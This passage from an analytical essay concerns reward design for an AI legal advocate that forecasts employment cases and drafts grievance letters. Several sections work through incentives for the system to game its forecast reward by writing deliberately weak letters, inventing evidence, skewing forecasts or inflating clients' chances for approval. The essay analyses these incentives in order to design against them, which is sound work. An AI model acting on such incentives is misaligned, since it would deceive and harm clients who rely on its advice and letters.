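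These students played the parties to a dispute, not their lawyers, but *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) tested advocates. Across six semesters, 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading, as counsel for one side or as a judge. Afterwards, more than half of those who argued for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who argued for the respondent. Most of them had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier.

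Advocates' bias towards their own side may not come from wanting to win. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) studied lay people who sketched pleadings for the prosecution or the defence. As Spamann notes, they point out that the bias persists after people give up the role and have no reason to favour a side. If the bias comes from building a coherent story out of the evidence, a language model with no stake in the result could show it too. More information about the case may not reduce the bias. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that background information about a dispute made negotiators' judgements of fairness more one-sided.

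Telling people to be neutral does little. Spamann reminded a random half of the students in two semesters that they were now giving an opinion as a "neutral, sober observer". The reminder had no detectable effect. Babcock and Loewenstein had earlier warned negotiators about the bias. The negotiators expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better in the motorcycle dispute. It reduced the average gap between the two sides' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%. There were only 23 pairs in that group, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a remaining gap of more than $15,000, so the data don't justify Babcock and colleagues' conclusion that no self-serving bias remained. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found that practising lawyers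 were no better calibrated after listing reasons they might fail, so the exercise may bring opponents' guesses closer together without making either side accurate.

Language models are also overconfident when they argue a side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue assigned sides in 60 policy debates and privately state their chance of winning after each of three speeches. Only one side can win, so the average should have been 50%. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. After the closing speeches, both sides put their chances at 75% or more in 61.7% of debates. Some models may have believed they were the better debater, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. Average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they told the models that each side had exactly a 50% chance,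 the average began at 50% but ended at 57.1%.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of them forecast the same debates without taking a side. Their overconfidence might therefore be general and have little to do with arguing a side. Models also don't always believe the side they argue. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer.

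A developer could directly and inexpensively test whether drafting biases a model's forecasts, using dated files from closed cases. The same model would forecast each case before any drafting, after drafting for the claimant, and after drafting for the employer. As Spamann points out, systematic differences between forecasts reveal bias even if nobody knows the true probability, because at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. Nobody appears to have run this test on grievances.

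### Making a forecast come true

Suppose one system forecasts a win probability *q*, writes the letter and earns a forecast reward. If the letter gives the claim a win probability *p*, the expected Brier loss can be written as:

*q*² + *p*(1 − 2*q*)

After a forecast of 40%, a good letter that gives the client a 60% chance of winning has an expected loss of 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. A poor letter that gives them a 20% chance has an expected loss of 0.20, so the system gets a lower loss by writing the poor letter. If the client were Dana, getting the poor letter instead of the good one would cost her 0.4 × £2,050 = £820 on average.

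The system can improve its score by lowering the client's chances when the forecast is below 50% and by raising them when it is above 50%. A forecast above 50% therefore gives it a reason to write a strong letter or to invent an email. If it could choose both the forecast and the letter, it could get a perfect score by forecasting 0% and writing a letter that was certain to fail. The models that Tan and colleagues trained on the Brier term alone did something similar, answering every question wrongly with low confidence. Nobody appears to have looked for this behavior in legal drafting, where the system would also have to learn which letters fail.

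The theory of scoring rules usually assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event being forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that assumes neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) dropped the assumption in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. In one of their examples, a company runs a prediction market on whether a product will be released, and the market may give its staff a reason to sabotage the release.

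Instead of separating the two tasks, the developer could add a bonus of 1 for each win, as Damani and colleagues did for correct answers. A better letter would then never lower the expected reward, because the bonus gained from a higher *p* is at least as large as any extra Brier loss. Shi and colleagues work out which proper scoring rules have this property. They also show that avoiding bad incentives can cost the payer roughly *n* times as much when there are *n* forecasters, but a developer doesn't pay money for the rewards in a training run.

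However, the bonus is an outcome reward, so it has some of the same problems as other outcome rewards. It rewards the system for the invented email and can also reward it for overstating a client's chances. If unfiled claims bring no reward, the system gains by telling someone with a 20% chance that they have 24%, because that puts them over the 23% threshold for filing. An assessor that doesn't write the letter doesn't need this bonus.

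### Forecasts that influence the client

A forecast can change the ruling even if the letter is honest, because the client reads the forecast. A client told they have a 20% chance may not bother to look for a witness. Forecasts that affect the events they predict are called performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse them in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, and distinguish this influence from the effects of the forecaster's later actions, such as writing a bad letter.

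A forecast can be called honest if it still matches the forecaster's belief after it has been made. Under this definition, every strictly proper scoring rule provably gives a dishonest forecast a better score in some situations where only one forecast is honest.

Suppose a client's win probability is 24% plus 0.4 times the forecast, because encouraged clients gather more evidence. The only honest forecast is 40%, since 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.4, and its expected Brier score is 0.240. A forecast of 20% lowers the true chance to 32% and scores 0.232, which is slightly better. The assessor would therefore score better by giving the client a forecast that is 12 points too low and reduces their chance of winning.

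Taking the drafting away from the assessor doesn't solve this, because the client still sees the forecast. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the true probability as the developer wants, provided there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect results. But any such rule penalizes errors far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast badly where the penalty is small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) proposes a simpler class of rules, also for two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can offer the same guarantee for three outcomes, such as a win, a loss and a settlement.

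Their more practical suggestion is to hold case outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecasts. Training on closed cases does this, since a new forecast can't change an old ruling. Those rulings still reflect the advice clients had at the time, so the developer would have to check the forecasts again once clients began to act on them.

Forecasts can also influence which route a client takes. Suppose a client can either bring an internal grievance with a 5% chance of success or go to a tribunal with a 50% chance, and the developer scores only the forecast for the route they choose. Honest forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.0475 for the grievance and 0.25 for the tribunal, where lower is better. The assessor could therefore improve its score by understating the client's chances at the tribunal, and if the client then chose the grievance, no tribunal ruling would expose the error. Hudson's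 *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that rewarding accuracy creates this incentive to favour predictable actions. The incentive disappears if several forecasters compete and each gains only what the others lose. A developer could use two competing assessors, but would have to run both on every case.

### What a combined reward trades away

Developers could reward one system for both accuracy and approval. Suppose approval rises evenly with the forecast *f*, from 60% at a forecast of 0% to 90% at a forecast of 100%. If the developer gives approval a weight *w*, the expected reward is:

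*w*(0.6 + 0.3*f*) − (*f* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

This is highest when *f* = *p* + 0.15*w*, capped at 100%. The table shows the forecast that earns the most reward for each group.

| Group | True win probability | Approval weight 1 | Approval weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Middling | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Weak | 5% | 20% | 35% |

With a weight of 1, every forecast is 15 points too high. The weak clients' forecasts still stay below the 23% filing threshold, but a middling client might turn down a fair settlement. With a weight of 2, all 500 weak clients file, as they would with an advocate trained on approval alone. To keep the exaggeration below one point, the developer would have to give accuracy about 15 times as much weight as approval, which would leave approval little influence over anything else.

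This argument applies only if the other reward depends on the forecast. General ratings of the advice almost certainly do, but a client's answer to "does the letter give the right date?" probably doesn't, so adding it would do little harm. Human experts can face a similar conflict, and Boutilier (2012) studies how to reward forecasters who have a stake in the decision they advise on. Rewarding the assessor only for its forecast avoids having to guess which ratings depend on that forecast.

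### A separated design

A design that follows from these arguments could work like this:

1. The system collects the client's account and documents, including anything the other side has sent, and asks what the other side is likely to argue.
2. The assessor receives this material without the client's hopes or preferred answer.
3. The assessor forecasts the ruling, assuming that the client will send a competent standard letter. It also gives its reasons and says what evidence would change the figure.
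4. The system stores the forecast, with the date, before any drafting starts.
5. The client sees the forecast and the reasons, and decides whether to go ahead.
6. If the client goes ahead, the drafter writes the letter. The developer rewards it for accuracy, completeness and clarity.
7. When the ruling arrives, the developer uses it to score the assessor's forecast and nothing else.

Removing the client's hopes requires some care, because complaints often contain facts. If the colleague whose bonus angers Dana had also resigned in early July and was still paid, that would be useful evidence. The assessor should see the original documents as well as any summary, so that nobody can leave out an awkward one. If the file contains material from both sides, the assessor doesn't need to know which side is asking. Withholding that information would also make it harder for any optimism towards users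 that the model learned in training to affect the forecast. When the client's account is the only source, however, the assessor can easily guess which side is asking.

The assessor also needs the opposing case, which most clients can't supply. A separate component could write the employer's likely reply or, more simply, list the weaknesses in the client's case. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) uses a related idea, adding lawyer agents to a judgment prediction system to reduce its bias towards guilty verdicts.

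The assessor forecasts each ruling as if the client will send a standard letter, so that the forecast reflects the strength of the case and not the skill of the drafter. The ruling, however, depends on the letter the client actually sends. Suppose the drafter improves and the middling clients now win 50% of their cases instead of 40%. A forecast of 40% is still right for a standard letter, but its average Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.26, so the assessor will learn to forecast rulings on the improved letters. This does clients no harm as long as the developer updates the definition of a standard letter and doesn't mistake better drafting for stronger claims.

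A developer can reward the drafter for letters that are accurate, complete and clear. A checker can compare each statement with the client's documents and account, and confirm that the letter includes the clause, the error and the remedy. A reader new to the case can test clarity by saying what the letter asks for. Because the reward doesn't depend on winning, the drafter has no incentive to invent an email. But the drafter also can't learn from rulings which letters persuade people. A developer could find that out by occasionally assigning clients at random to one of two honest writing styles.

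The drafter should see the assessor's reasons but not its estimate of the chance of success. Dana's case depends on one date, and the drafter needs that information to address the date in the letter. The 10% estimate wouldn't improve the letter and could make it half-hearted.

### Prompts, models and organisations

Developers can separate the two jobs to different degrees.

| Arrangement | What it separates | What the parts still share |
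|---|---|---|
| One model with two prompts | The order of work and what each part sees | Training, blind spots and owner |
| Two separately trained models | The rewards as well | Owner, and often the base model and its blind spots |
| Two organisations | Commercial incentives as well | Possibly the same base model |

Using separate prompts takes little extra work, and it addresses the problem seen in the motorcycle experiment because the model makes its forecast before it takes a side. But separate prompts don't separate the rewards. If the developer trains one set of weights on both jobs, what the model learns from pleasing clients as a drafter can affect its forecasts as an assessor.

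Separately trained models solve that problem, but a company that charges for letters still profits when the assessor encourages people. The company might, for example, release whichever version of the assessor led more clients to buy letters. A separate organisation would not have this incentive if it earned the same fee whatever its forecast, but it would need the client's permission to see the file, and somebody would have to pay it.

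### What has been tested

Researchers have tested parts of this design, mostly on people or on other tasks. The experiments with students support forecasting before taking a side. They also support listing weaknesses, though less consistently. Turtel and colleagues' results on news events support the forecast reward, and Papadatos and Freedman's results with poem prompts give some reason to hide the client's hopes.

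Nobody appears to have tested the whole design. The assumption of a standard letter, the drafter's three rewards and the rule that the drafter sees only the reasons are all proposals. A first experiment could give the same closed cases to one system that both assesses merit and drafts, one model with two prompts, and two separately trained models. The developer would compare their Brier scores, and experts would count the errors in each letter without knowing which system wrote it. This test would be quick, but it couldn't show whether clients make better decisions about filing or settling.

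### Legal aid and legal expenses insurance

Human institutions already separate these jobs, at least in part. In England and Wales, the Civil Legal Aid (Merits Criteria) Regulations 2013 sort cases by their prospects of success. "Very good" means at least 80%, "good" means 60% to 80%, and "moderate" means 50% to 60%. Public funding for full representation in court usually requires at least moderate prospects. For money claims, the likely damages must also exceed the likely costs, by a wider margin if the prospects are weaker. The Legal Aid Agency decides, but the solicitor who wants to take the case normally supplies the estimate, so the separation depends on the agency's power to disagree. A client can ask for a review of a refusal and then appeal to an independent adjudicator.

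Legal expenses insurance, which many people in Britain have as part of their home insurance, works similarly. Policies typically pay for a case only if it is more likely than not to succeed, and the insurer asks a lawyer whether it is. If the client's own lawyer disagrees, an independent barrister's opinion usually settles the matter. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints about insurers, generally lets an insurer rely on a qualified lawyer's opinion unless it is obviously wrong.

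Both arrangements use a threshold of about 50%, which would exclude all 300 middling clients in the earlier example and deprive them of 660 units. That can make sense for the taxpayer or the insurer, who pays the lawyers but receives little or none of the gain. It would be a mistake for an AI advocate to copy this threshold, because its letters cost very little and the right threshold is the client's own. The legal aid rules also permit funding for some cases with weaker or uncertain prospects if, for instance, the case is of overwhelming importance to the client.

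The insurance arrangement also shows that a separate assessor isn't necessarily neutral. An insurer saves money whenever the opinion is unfavourable, so a lawyer who depends on its business has some reason to be pessimistic. An AI assessor paid for by an employer or insurer could have the same bias, particularly if its owner chose the version that discouraged the most claims.

### Objections to separation

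Drafting often uncovers facts that the assessor needs. When the drafter writes that Dana told her manager on 2 July, it has to ask how she told him, and she may then remember the text message. A forecast made before this would be too low. The drafter should send new facts, including unfavourable ones, back to the assessor, which should then make a second forecast. The system keeps both forecasts. If the second forecasts are much more accurate than the first, the assessor isn't asking enough questions at the start.

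The assessor should receive the new fact but not the letter. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists biases that can affect language models when they judge text, including favoring long answers and deferring to authoritative references. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examines how much legal content and rhetorical form each contribute to persuading a model acting as a judge. If form matters, a letter full of citations could raise the forecast without improving the client's chances.

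Another objection is that two copies of one model will make the same mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each miss a fatal flaw in 20% of cases will both miss it in only 4%, but two copies of one model might both miss it in nearly 20%. *Justice or Prejudice?* also describes self-enhancement bias, in which a model favours its own text, so an assessor might overrate a letter drafted by another copy of the same model.

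This weakens the case for separation as a way of catching errors, but not the case for separate rewards. Even a copy of the same model has no incentive to flatter the client or spoil the letter if doing so earns it no reward. To catch more errors, a developer could build the assessor and the drafter on different base models, then test both on files with planted mistakes to see whether they miss the same ones. Models from different companies may still miss some of the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text.

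A company with limited staff may also use the forecast to decide whom to help, and turn away anyone below 50%, as legal aid usually does. The 100 clients with unfamiliar claims, whom the advocate wrongly gave a 5% chance, would then be unable to get a letter even if they wanted to go ahead. The drafter should therefore write for any client who has seen the forecast and still wants to file, as long as the letter is truthful and the claim isn't an abuse of the process. Independent review of a random sample of discouraged clients would help show whether the low forecasts were right.

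Finally, an opponent may try to get hold of the forecast. Suppose Dana's employer thinks she has a 70% chance of winning at a tribunal, and a hearing would cost it £300 more than a settlement. It should be willing to pay up to £1,400 + £300 = £1,700 to settle. If it learned that her adviser put her chances at 40% and accepted that estimate, its limit would fall to £1,100. The list of weaknesses could harm her position even more.

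The law may not protect her. In England, legal advice privilege keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential, but in 2013 the UK Supreme Court refused to extend it to accountants who give legal advice about tax. It probably wouldn't cover an AI system that isn't working for a lawyer either. A separate privilege covers documents made mainly for litigation that is under way or reasonably in prospect, but it may not cover a forecast made before an internal grievance.

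A single chatbot has much the same problem, because the conversation in which it assesses the case is also a record. But a separated design makes the assessment easier to find and quote. Deleting the assessment would protect the client, but the developer could then never score the forecast. The developer could instead keep only the forecast probability, the date and the eventual ruling, without the client's name, and leave the reasons with the client. That would be enough to calculate a Brier score, though not to find out why a forecast was wrong. The advocate should also warn clients, before they describe the weak points of their case, that the other side might later read what they write.
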